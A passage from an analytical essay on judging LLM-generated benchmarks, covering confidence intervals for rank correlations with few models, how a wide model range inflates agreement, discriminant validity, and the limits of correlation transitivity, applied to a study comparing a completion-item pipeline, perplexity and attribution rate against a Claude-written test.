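| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 | −0.60 to 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.53 to 0.98 | −0.18 to 0.92 |
| 13 | 0.69 to 0.97 | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| 21 | 0.77 to 0.96 | 0.23 to 0.82 |
| 86 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.44 to 0.72 |

With only five models, even a correlation of 0.9 is almost uninformative. With 13 models, the correlation of 0.61 for open questions has a confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.87, which overlaps the interval for multiple choice. The lower correlation for open questions is plausible because it appeared with most of the generators, but those comparisons all used the same 13 models, so they are not independent. BenchMaker's correlation of 0.969 with 21 models is more precise, with an interval of 0.92 to 0.99.

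Fisher's method fails for the perfect ranking in *YourBench*, because z is infinite when r is 1. Two unrelated tests would rank eight models in the same order only once in 40,320 times, so the agreement was almost certainly not luck. But two tests with a true correlation somewhat below 1 can also rank eight models identically, especially if the models differ widely in ability.

The intervals are accurate enough for Pearson's correlation, slightly too narrow for Spearman's, and not valid for Kendall's. They are also calculated as if each model were an independent draw. Several of the 13 models in Majurski and Matuszek's study were Llama or Gemma models, and models from the same family often have similar strengths, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

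Evidence from existing benchmarks suggests that the choice of models matters about as much as these formulas imply. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 40 benchmarks using results for over 200 models. The τ between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, two tests of chat ability, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models included. With small sets of models, the standard deviation of τ across random selections approached 0.25.

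### How a wide range of models inflates agreement

Almost any test can separate a very weak model from a very strong one. A comparison that includes many such pairs will therefore show high agreement, even if the tests rank every pair of closely matched models differently.

The size of the effect follows from the standard error of the scores. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same knowledge, and differ only in which items they happen to contain. If the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of S and each measured score has a standard error of E, the expected correlation between the tests is

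r = S² / (S² + E²)

With 200 items on each test, E is about 3.5 points. If the candidates range from very small to very large and S is 15 points, r is 225/237 = 0.95. If they are all of similar strength and S is 5 points, r is 25/37 = 0.68. The questions are equally good in both cases, so the difference in r comes only from the choice of models.

Perlitz and colleagues found this pattern in real benchmarks. Rankings from different benchmarks matched less closely for neighbouring models, such as those in places 3 to 7, than for random sets of the same size, and the difference grew as the sets got smaller. Different benchmarks almost never had the same top three models in the same order.

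A long time span has the same effect as a wide range of sizes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *benchmark correlations* that one benchmark of long tasks has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on nearly any test.

Two tests can rank models similarly across a wide range but differently within a smaller group. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined a public leaderboard of 4,576 models. Across all the models, scores on competition mathematics and on a test of reasoning about long stories had a correlation of about +0.5, because larger models did better on both. Within a selected group of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64, meaning that models that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other.

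This may be why BenchMaker's correlation with MMLU-Pro was 0.969 in one study and 0.68 in another, although the studies also used different generators. For the same reason, the 86-model comparison is of limited use for choosing between five models with 8 billion parameters. That choice requires the correlation among models of about that strength, which will almost certainly be lower than 0.91.

### How much agreement to expect

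A τ of 0.65 between a model-written test and a human-written one is often at least as high as the τ between two human-written tests. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 benchmarks to 11 models and averaged each benchmark's τ with the others in its area. The averages ranged from 0.52, for a set of competition mathematics problems, to 0.79. MMLU-Pro, the reference for several of the comparisons above, averaged 0.65. Its area included tests of emotional intelligence and instruction following, so it would probably agree better with other exams on academic subjects.

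The choice of reference test also makes a large difference. In the data from Perlitz and colleagues, one test of chat ability had a τ of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, though all three are meant to measure similar things. They recommend combining several reference tests by calculating the share of other models that each model beats on each test, then averaging each model's shares across the tests. Together, combining references, using more models and picking them at random, and judging the result against other benchmarks cut the standard deviation of the agreement scores from 0.31 to 0.10.

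Their method replaces fixed thresholds, such as 0.8, with a relative one. The builder calculates how strongly other established tests correlate with the reference, and accepts the new test if its correlation is no more than one standard deviation below their average. If established tests average a τ of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.08, a new test needs at least 0.62.

Fixed thresholds are also misleading because the measures have different scales. Across pairs of benchmarks, Perlitz and colleagues found that Pearson's r was roughly 0.86τ + 0.21, where τ is Kendall's correlation. A τ of 0.70 corresponds to an r of about 0.81. Agreement will therefore seem better in a paper that reports only Pearson correlations than in one that reports Kendall's.

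### Does the test measure the field or general ability?

A high correlation with a human-written chemistry test doesn't prove that a generated test measures knowledge of chemistry. Models that are good at chemistry are usually good at history too, so a history test might have ranked them just as well.

In psychology, a test has convergent validity if it agrees strongly with other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of different things. A domain test needs both, so its ranking of models should be closer to the ranking from a human-written test in its own field than to rankings from tests in other fields.

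Many benchmarks fail the discriminant part. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators claimed to measure. After excluding eight benchmarks whose scores were unreliable or bunched together, they found that knowledge tests agreed with reasoning tests about as well as with other knowledge tests. They also predicted which items each model would answer correctly, and the predictions were hardly better when they assumed separate abilities for knowledge and reasoning tests than when they assumed a single shared ability.

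Academic fields are even harder to separate. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, from biology to economics. Sha and Zhao estimated how many independent dimensions its subject scores contain, using

ED = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here the λᵢ are the amounts of variation along each independent direction in the scores. ED would be 14 if the model rankings in the 14 subjects were unrelated, and 1 if they were all the same. It was 1.1, which would put about 95% of the variation along the first direction if there were only two. Across a wide range of models, a generated biology test could therefore agree very well with MMLU-Pro's biology questions while measuring little except each model's general capability. The correlations reported above for MMLU and MMLU-Pro don't rule this out.

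Tests can also agree because they have the same format. Desai and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of shared topic and shared scoring format across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for topic. Tests graded by a language model formed their own cluster. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) likewise found that agreement occurred mainly among benchmarks from the same family or with the same question format.

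Majurski and Matuszek's generated open questions on two recent documents ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97, but rankings from their open questions agreed much less with those from human-written ones. Agreement with a second test from the same generator is therefore weak evidence that the first test is valid.

Desai and colleagues test whether a benchmark measures the ability it is labeled with. They take its average correlation with tests of some other ability and subtract its average correlation with tests of the claimed ability. A clearly positive result means the label is probably wrong. One well-known test of social bias correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15. Its questions describe ambiguous situations, and a model that reasons poorly can fail them without being biased.

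The same subtraction works for fields. Suppose a generated chemistry test has a correlation of 0.90 with a human-written chemistry test and 0.80 with a history test. The difference of 0.10 is in the right direction but looks small, because general ability raises both figures. A partial correlation removes it. If each of the three tests has a correlation of g with general ability, measured by the average score on tests in other fields, then

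partial r = (r − g²) / (1 − g²)

With g = 0.86, the correlation with chemistry becomes 0.62 and the one with history 0.23, so the test seems to measure something specific to chemistry. If both had been near 0.2, general ability would have explained almost all of the high raw correlations.

However, even a good test can have a low partial correlation. If none of the models knows more chemistry than its general ability would predict, a perfect chemistry test would find no chemistry-specific differences between them. The comparison is more informative if some of the models have had extra training in chemistry.

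### Checking a new test

These findings suggest the following procedure for a builder who wants to know how far to trust a new test's ranking.

1. **Find human-written tests to compare with.** Two or three in the same field are better than one. Use the same question format and the same scoring for all of them. If the field has no exam, as with archaeological conservation, have the same generator write a second test with the same instructions for a related field that has one, such as chemistry. This checks the method but not the items of the actual test, which still need reading.
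2. **Choose the models.** Perlitz and colleagues recommend at least ten, and 20 or more would be better. They should come from several developers and not be related to the generator. At least ten should be about as strong as the candidates that the test is for.
3. **Work out how many items the test needs.** To put two models in the right order four times out of five takes about 0.71·d/δ² independent items, where d is the share of items that only one of the two gets right and δ is the true gap between their scores. If d is 30%, that means 85 items for a gap of five points and about 530 for a gap of two.
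4. **Calculate the correlation within the field, with its interval.** Do this for all the models, then again for those of similar strength. The figure for similar models is the one that matters for choosing between close candidates. To allow for related models, draw whole model families at random, with replacement, and recalculate the correlation a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.
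5. **Find out how well the human-written test agrees with itself.** Split its items at random into two halves and correlate the models' scores on them. With k = 2, the formula for averages converts the result into an estimate for the full test. If that is only 0.75 among similar models, a generated test that reaches 0.70 has done about as well as anyone could ask.
6. **Compare with other fields.** The correlation should be lower for human-written tests in unrelated fields, especially after removing general ability. If it isn't, the ranking may still be right, but an existing general exam would have given it without a new test.
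7. **Look at the models that changed places.** For each pair whose order differs between the tests, check whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. Where it is, read the items that only one of the two models got right. A cluster of items with the same fault, or from the same few chunks, is something the builder can repair before running the comparison again on a fresh set of models.

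## Using a generated test to judge other measures of knowledge

Once results from a generated test have agreed with those from a human-written one, researchers may use the generated test as the reference benchmark for other measures of knowledge. A fault in the generated test can then distort their judgment of every measure they compare with it.

Sharma and colleagues wanted to show that their pipeline for extracting completion items from research papers measures knowledge of a field better than perplexity does. Before using Claude Sonnet 4's test as the reference, they compared it with the items they had picked by hand from a textbook.

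### Claude's test against a textbook

The hand-picked test has 281 completion items from the 2025 edition of *Understanding Deep Learning*. Sharma and colleagues treat it as the ground truth because no language model was used to make it. Six base models completed both these items and Claude's items on artificial intelligence, and the Pearson correlation between their results on the two sets was 0.91 (p = 0.012).

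The p-value means that, with six models, two unrelated tests would produce a correlation this far from zero only about 1.2% of the time. That is good evidence that the tests are related, but not that they agree closely, because the 95% confidence interval around 0.91, calculated by Fisher's method, runs from about 0.38 to 0.99.

The word "rank" can also mislead here, because the 0.91 is a correlation between the models' trimmed mean prediction ranks, not between their positions when ordered from best to worst. Suppose six models have mean prediction ranks of 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 and 40 on the textbook items, and 6, 8, 5, 7, 4 and 20 on Claude's. Pearson's correlation is 0.95, but Spearman's is only 0.14. The last model is by far the worst on both tests, but the other five are ordered very differently, and the model in fifth place on the textbook items comes first on Claude's. The real models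 may have been more evenly spread, but a high Pearson correlation doesn't establish that the two tests put them in the same order.

### The three measures compared with it

The pipeline uses all of a field's keywords, about 300, of which only the top 20 went to Claude. It searches the full text of research papers for sentences whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to a keyword, and drops very short ones. For each keyword, it lists typical words from the matching sentences. It then cuts each sentence just before one of these words, at least ten tokens in, and uses that word as the correct answer. With up to 50 items per keyword, a field can have up to about 15,000 items.

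There are two variants, which differ in how they choose the typical words. The TF (term frequency) variant takes the words that occur most often with a keyword, leaving out any that occur with more than 80% of all keywords. The TF-IDF variant lowers this limit to 50% and gives extra weight to words that occur with few other keywords. The usual formula is

weight = count × ln(N/n)

where N is the number of keywords and n is the number of keywords with which the word occurs. Suppose "regression" occurs 400 times with one keyword and appears with 150 of 300 keywords, while "AdaBoost" occurs 90 times and appears with only five. Their weights are 277 and 368, so the rarer word comes out ahead. For "machine learning", the TF list includes "Regression" and "Forest", and the TF-IDF list includes "XGBoost" and "AdaBoost".

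Sharma and colleagues measured perplexity on scientific papers from M2D2, a collection of texts sorted by field.

The remaining measure is the attribution rate, also called the attributes rate. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced it to study how facts become available inside a model as it processes a subject. A language model consists of a stack of layers, and researchers can convert the internal state at any layer into an ordering of tokens. The attribution rate is

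rate = |T ∩ A| / |T|

Here T is the set of the top 50 tokens at a given layer and A is a set of tokens related to the subject. If the input is "reinforcement learning" and 35 of the top 50 tokens are in A ("policy", "reward", "agent" and so on), the rate is 70%. Geva and colleagues found that the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Sharma and colleagues used the rate at the last layer to measure all of the model's knowledge about the subject.

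Claude's test is scored by prediction rank, where a lower rank means more knowledge. A higher attribution rate should mean more knowledge, so a good attribution rate would have a strong negative correlation with the test's scores. A good perplexity measure would have a strong positive correlation with them, because lower perplexity should also mean more knowledge.

### What the comparisons found

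The first experiment used seven models, the original Llama 2 7B and six versions that the researchers trained further on papers from different fields. Four versions were each trained on one field: artificial intelligence, computational linguistics, culture and the humanities, or materials science. The other two were trained on artificial intelligence and then on either culture and the humanities or materials science. The correlation with Claude's test was 0.97 for the TF variant and 0.89 for the TF-IDF variant. Perplexity had a weaker correlation, and the attribution rate had none.

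The second experiment trained a single copy of Llama 2 7B on 12 fields in a row, from the least to the most similar to artificial intelligence, and tested it after each field. Sharma and colleagues write that the ranks on Claude's test at first "decrease", then stay fairly stable, and finally "increase", in line with the growing similarity of the training texts. Since a lower prediction rank is better, this makes sense only if "decrease" means that performance got worse. Both variants of the pipeline showed a similar pattern. Neither perplexity nor the attribution rate clearly correlated with Claude's test.

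Perplexity did much better when the models came from different developers. Across eight base models tested on economics, it correlated highly with Claude's test, as did both variants of the pipeline. Perplexity was unreliable for chat models, but the pipeline still agreed with Claude's test on six of them. The pipeline agreed with Claude's test for both base and chat models in all four fields, which also included population biology and the physics of social systems.

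| Experiment | Field | Models | Pipeline | Perplexity | Attribution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately adapted Llama 2 7B | AI | 7 | 0.97 (TF), 0.89 (TF-IDF) | Weaker | None |
| Llama 2 7B trained on 12 fields in a row | AI | 13 versions | Similar course | No clear correlation | No clear correlation |
| Base models | Economics | 8 | Strong | High | Weak |
| Chat models | Economics | 6 | Strong | Unreliable | Not described |

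An earlier version of the paper, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the generator and median ranks instead of trimmed means, had a similar result for eight models tested on artificial intelligence. The TF variant and perplexity correlated significantly with Claude's test, but the attribution rate did not.

Perplexity worked well for comparing different base models but poorly for tracking changes in one model. This may be partly because the eight base models varied widely, with the much weaker GPT-2 among them. Versions of one 7-billion-parameter model differ far less, so other influences on perplexity can hide the differences in knowledge. These results give someone choosing among unrelated base models little reason to give up perplexity, which needs no test.

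The 13 versions in the second experiment are also weaker evidence than 13 separate models. Each version started from the one before, so neighbouring results are similar. Two measures that both change slowly from one version to the next can correlate well by chance.

### What two strong correlations guarantee about a third

The argument is that the pipeline should agree with the textbook items because it agrees with Claude's test, which agrees with those items.

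Two measures can each correlate positively with a third but negatively with each other. Paulos (2010), in *Who's Counting*, gives an example from baseball. Players who hit more triples tend to have more hits overall, and so do players who hit more home runs, but triples and home runs can be negatively correlated. A plausible reason is that triples depend on speed and home runs depend on strength.

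If two measures both correlate strongly enough with a third, though, they must also correlate with each other. A measure's results for a set of models, minus their average, can be treated as an arrow with one coordinate for each model. The Pearson correlation between two measures is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. If the textbook measure has a correlation of 0.91 with Claude's, their arrows are 24.5 degrees apart, and if the pipeline's has a correlation of 0.97 with Claude's, those arrows are 14.1 degrees apart. The textbook and pipeline arrows can then be at most 38.6 degrees apart, so the correlation between those two measures must be at least 0.78.

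The same limit can be written without angles:

r₁₃ ≥ r₁₂·r₂₃ − √( (1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₂₃²) )

The limit is 0.883 − 0.101 = 0.78 when r₁₂ = 0.91 (the textbook and Claude) and r₂₃ = 0.97 (Claude and the TF variant). It is 0.62 for the TF-IDF variant, where r₂₃ = 0.89. *When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves the limit and shows that it can't be tightened without more information about the three measures.

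The guarantee disappears quickly as the correlations get weaker. According to *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least*, the third correlation is sure to be positive only if the squares of the other two add up to more than 1. Two correlations of 0.7 fail that condition, because their squares add up to 0.98. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, worked out how strong two correlations must be to guarantee a given value for the third. If the two are equal, each must be 0.95 to guarantee 0.8, and about 0.975 to guarantee 0.9.

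The limit is a worst case, and the third correlation is usually higher. *When is correlation transitive* also proves that if nothing else is known about the three measures, the third correlation's expected value is the product of the other two, which here would be 0.91 × 0.97 = 0.88.

### Why the guarantee doesn't apply here

The arrows and their coordinates must be based on the same models, but in this study they aren't. The 0.91 comes from six different base models and the 0.97 from seven versions of Llama 2 7B, so no formula can combine the two figures.

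This matters because a test that compares different models well can still be bad at detecting what extra training has changed. Suppose training on AI papers makes Llama 2 much better at completing sentences with fashionable terms, but teaches it nothing else about the field. Its results would improve on both Claude's items and the pipeline's, whose correct answers are mostly such terms, but might hardly change on textbook items about how neural networks work. The correlations of 0.91 and 0.97 would both be correct, yet among the adapted models, results on the pipeline's items could have no correlation with results on the textbook items.

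Even if the same models had taken part in both steps, the guarantee would depend on two uncertain estimates. Replacing 0.91 with the low end of its interval, 0.38, reduces the limit from 0.78 to 0.14. The interval for 0.97, which is based on seven models, starts at 0.80, and using both low ends gives a limit of −0.25.

Running the 281 textbook items on the adapted models would have avoided the problem. Both extra-training experiments were about artificial intelligence, the one field for which Sharma and colleagues had expert items. Scoring 281 short completions on 20 versions of a 7-billion-parameter model takes very little compute compared with training those versions.

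The other uses of Claude's test are harder to check. There are no expert items for economics, population biology or social physics, and for chat models, nobody compared Claude's test with the textbook. Perplexity and Claude's test disagree on chat models, and without that comparison it is hard to tell which is wrong. Either could be, because conversational training can worsen both perplexity and prediction ranks without removing any knowledge. The pipeline still agrees with Claude's test, but this doesn't show that the test is right, because conversational training would affect the pipeline in the same way.

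### Agreement from shared methods

Claude's test and the pipeline are alike in ways unrelated to knowledge. Both consist of completion items scored by trimmed mean prediction rank, and they share keywords. Perplexity is computed on a different collection of texts, counts every token, and uses probabilities instead of ranks. These differences likely explain some of why Claude's test agrees more with the pipeline than with perplexity.

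An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model's result on a completion test is the sum of three independent parts, which are knowledge of the field, skill at completing this kind of sentence, and luck. Their variances are 4, 4 and 1. Two completion tests share the knowledge and the skill, so their correlation is 8/9 = 0.89. Suppose perplexity also has a variance of 4 from knowledge, plus 4 from familiarity with the layout of research papers and 1 from luck. It shares only the knowledge with the completion tests, so its correlation with them is 4/9 = 0.44. (This treats all three measures as if higher were better.)

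Both kinds of measure are equally good by construction, since each has a correlation of 0.67 with knowledge itself. But a researcher with only the two earlier figures would conclude that perplexity is a much worse measure.

How much the format effect contributed in this study is unknown. The regression by Desai and colleagues suggests that it could be considerable, since a shared scoring format had about twice the effect of a shared topic. The shared keywords probably matter less, because Claude had only the top 20, whereas the pipeline's results cover about 300 and stayed consistent when the researchers tried 150 and 450.

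The choice of texts may have put perplexity at a further disadvantage, because the researchers also took the texts for the extra training from M2D2. A model can lower its perplexity on M2D2 papers by learning how that collection handles citations, formulas and section headings. It could learn this just as well from materials science papers as from AI papers, which would make perplexity on AI papers a poorer guide to what the model knows about AI.

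The pipeline may have had an advantage of its own. Its sentences come from RedPajama, an open collection designed to reproduce the original LLaMA's training data, so some of the tested models have probably trained on them, and remembering a sentence would help a model complete it. But Claude's items are mostly new sentences, and the pipeline still agreed with them, so memorised wording is unlikely to explain the whole result. A builder can avoid the issue by running the pipeline on papers published after the models' training data ends.

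The last layer is a poor place to measure the attribution rate because it mainly serves to predict the next token, which after "machine learning" is often an ordinary word such as "is". In the earlier version of their paper, Sharma and colleagues tracked token probabilities through the layers of GPT-2 XL and found that, from about layer 30, tokens related to the subject became less probable and ordinary words became more probable. Extra training changed the attribution rate most in the early and middle layers. These results suggest that a rate from a middle layer would have made a fairer comparison.

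The lists of related tokens also depend on the tokenizer. For "reinforcement learning", the Llama 2 list in the earlier version includes "cement", because Llama 2 splits "reinforcement" into pieces. This does no harm to comparisons between versions of Llama 2, but it adds noise to comparisons between model families.

### Evidence for the pipeline that does not need Claude

The best reply to these objections is that Sharma and colleagues also compared the pipeline directly with the textbook items. Across the same six base models, the TF variant reached a correlation of 0.99 (p < 0.001), with an interval from 0.91 to nearly 1. Claude's test is therefore not needed to judge the pipeline for base models in artificial intelligence.

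This result makes Claude's test look like an odd choice of reference. In the only comparison using expert items, the pipeline correlated more strongly with the ground truth (0.99) than did the test used to judge it (0.91), though with six models the difference could be chance. All three tests were given to the same models, so the limits on a third correlation do apply here, and the correlation between Claude's test and the pipeline must be between about 0.84 and 0.96. If the textbook and the pipeline were connected only through what each shares with Claude's test, their correlation should have been no higher than 0.91 × 0.96 = 0.87. It was 0.99, so they seem to share something that Claude's test lacks, possibly because people wrote the sentences in both for readers who wanted to learn, while Claude wrote to a template with a fixed set of endings.

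The 0.99 correlation is limited evidence for two reasons. First, Sharma and colleagues developed the pipeline and adjusted its settings on artificial intelligence, so their only comparison with expert items is in the field where the pipeline should do best. They rightly kept the settings fixed for the other three fields, but there they had only Claude's test as a check. Second, they don't report how well perplexity correlates with the textbook items, which is needed to show that the pipeline is better than perplexity. Perplexity might also have done well against the textbook, since it agreed well with Claude's test on base models.

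The other reply is that the adapted models ranked in a sensible order on the pipeline's AI items. Those trained on artificial intelligence or the related field of computational linguistics did better than those trained on materials science. This evidence doesn't depend on Claude's test, because the researchers knew in advance what each model had trained on. General ability is also unlikely to explain the order, because all seven were versions of the same model.

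It is less clear how badly perplexity fails this check. The earlier version of the paper describes the same experiment with GPT-2 XL, where perplexity followed the expected order on average but behaved oddly for two models. One was trained on artificial intelligence and then on materials science, and the other only on computational linguistics. It isn't obvious which should know more about artificial intelligence, because the first had trained on AI papers but finished on an unrelated field.

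A sensible order could also appear if a model had mostly picked up vocabulary. To investigate this, Sharma and colleagues checked which answer keys GPT-2 XL predicted better after training on AI papers. They embedded each key and measured its similarity to the phrase "Computer Science Artificial Intelligence". The quarter of keys whose predictions improved most were significantly more similar to the phrase than the quarter whose predictions improved least (p = 0.00003).

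The difference was also small, with a Cohen's d (the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.31. If both groups follow a bell curve, a random key from the most improved group is closer to the phrase than one from the least improved group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The 100 most improved keys include "reward", "agent" and "Markov", but also "paper", "proposed", "Table" and "future", which are common in academic writing generally. The 100 least improved include "autoencoders", "hyperparameters" and "backpropagate", perhaps because GPT-2 XL already predicted some of them well. Still, the lists suggest that the pipeline's score combines knowledge of artificial intelligence with familiarity with how researchers write, which is close to the criticism of perplexity.

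### Separating the measure from the text

The pipeline and perplexity differ both in which tokens they count and in how they score them. If the pipeline does better, either difference could be the reason.

| | Answer keys only | Every token in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | The pipeline | Not reported |
| Probability | Reported as a supplement | Perplexity |

In the supplementary results, Sharma and colleagues scored the items in the second training experiment by the probability of the key instead of its rank, and the pipeline and Claude's test still showed similar trends. This suggests that, for versions of one base model, the gain over perplexity comes mostly from choosing which tokens to score. A perplexity calculated only on technical terms might do nearly as well. Using ranks is easier to justify for chat models, whose probabilities are less well calibrated.

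Researchers can also keep perplexity as the measure but compute it on text that tests knowledge. *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025) used Brazilian law, medicine and accounting exams, all written for people, to track what models learned from extra training in each field, on the grounds that such documents may better reflect how much domain knowledge a model has learned. The law questions came from the Brazilian bar exam.

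That study also included Portuguese exams on other subjects and MMLU in English, which are useful controls. If training on legal texts improves results on the law exam by much more than on the other Portuguese exams, the model has probably learned something about law. If the gains are equal, it may only have become better at Portuguese. A worse result on MMLU would show that it had forgotten some of what it knew. These comparisons don't require a generated reference, but they are only possible in fields where people sit exams.

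### What a fair comparison would require

In a field without exams, a generated test can still be a useful reference if the comparison doesn't favor any measure. The test should include a format that none of the competing measures uses, such as open questions graded by a matcher for chat models, or multiple-choice items scored by option text for base models. If the pipeline agrees with these items as well as it does with Claude's completion items, a shared format can't explain the agreement.

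The generator should get its topics from a source outside the pipeline, such as a textbook's table of contents. A second generator from an unrelated developer should write another version of the test, because a measure that agrees with only one version may be reflecting that generator's tendencies.

All the measures should also use the same papers. The researchers could set aside some recent ones, run the pipeline on them, and calculate perplexity on the same text, once for all tokens and once for the technical terms alone. Bits per byte would make the results comparable across tokenizers. For the attribution rate, they would choose the best layer on one set of models and test it on another, since choosing the layer after seeing the results would give this measure an unfair advantage.

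Researchers should then give at least one expert-written set of items to every kind of model they want to make claims about. A hundred items per field would be enough to expose a badly wrong reference, but not to separate models that are close together. Adapted models and chat models each need their own check, because agreement among base models doesn't carry over to them.

Finally, the comparison needs enough models to show that one measure agrees better with the reference than another. Suppose the true correlation with the reference is 0.9 for the pipeline and 0.7 for perplexity, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. Detecting that difference four times out of five would take about 30 models. With six or seven, the difference will usually not be statistically significant, so a weaker correlation for perplexity in such a small group is only a reason to run a larger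 comparison.
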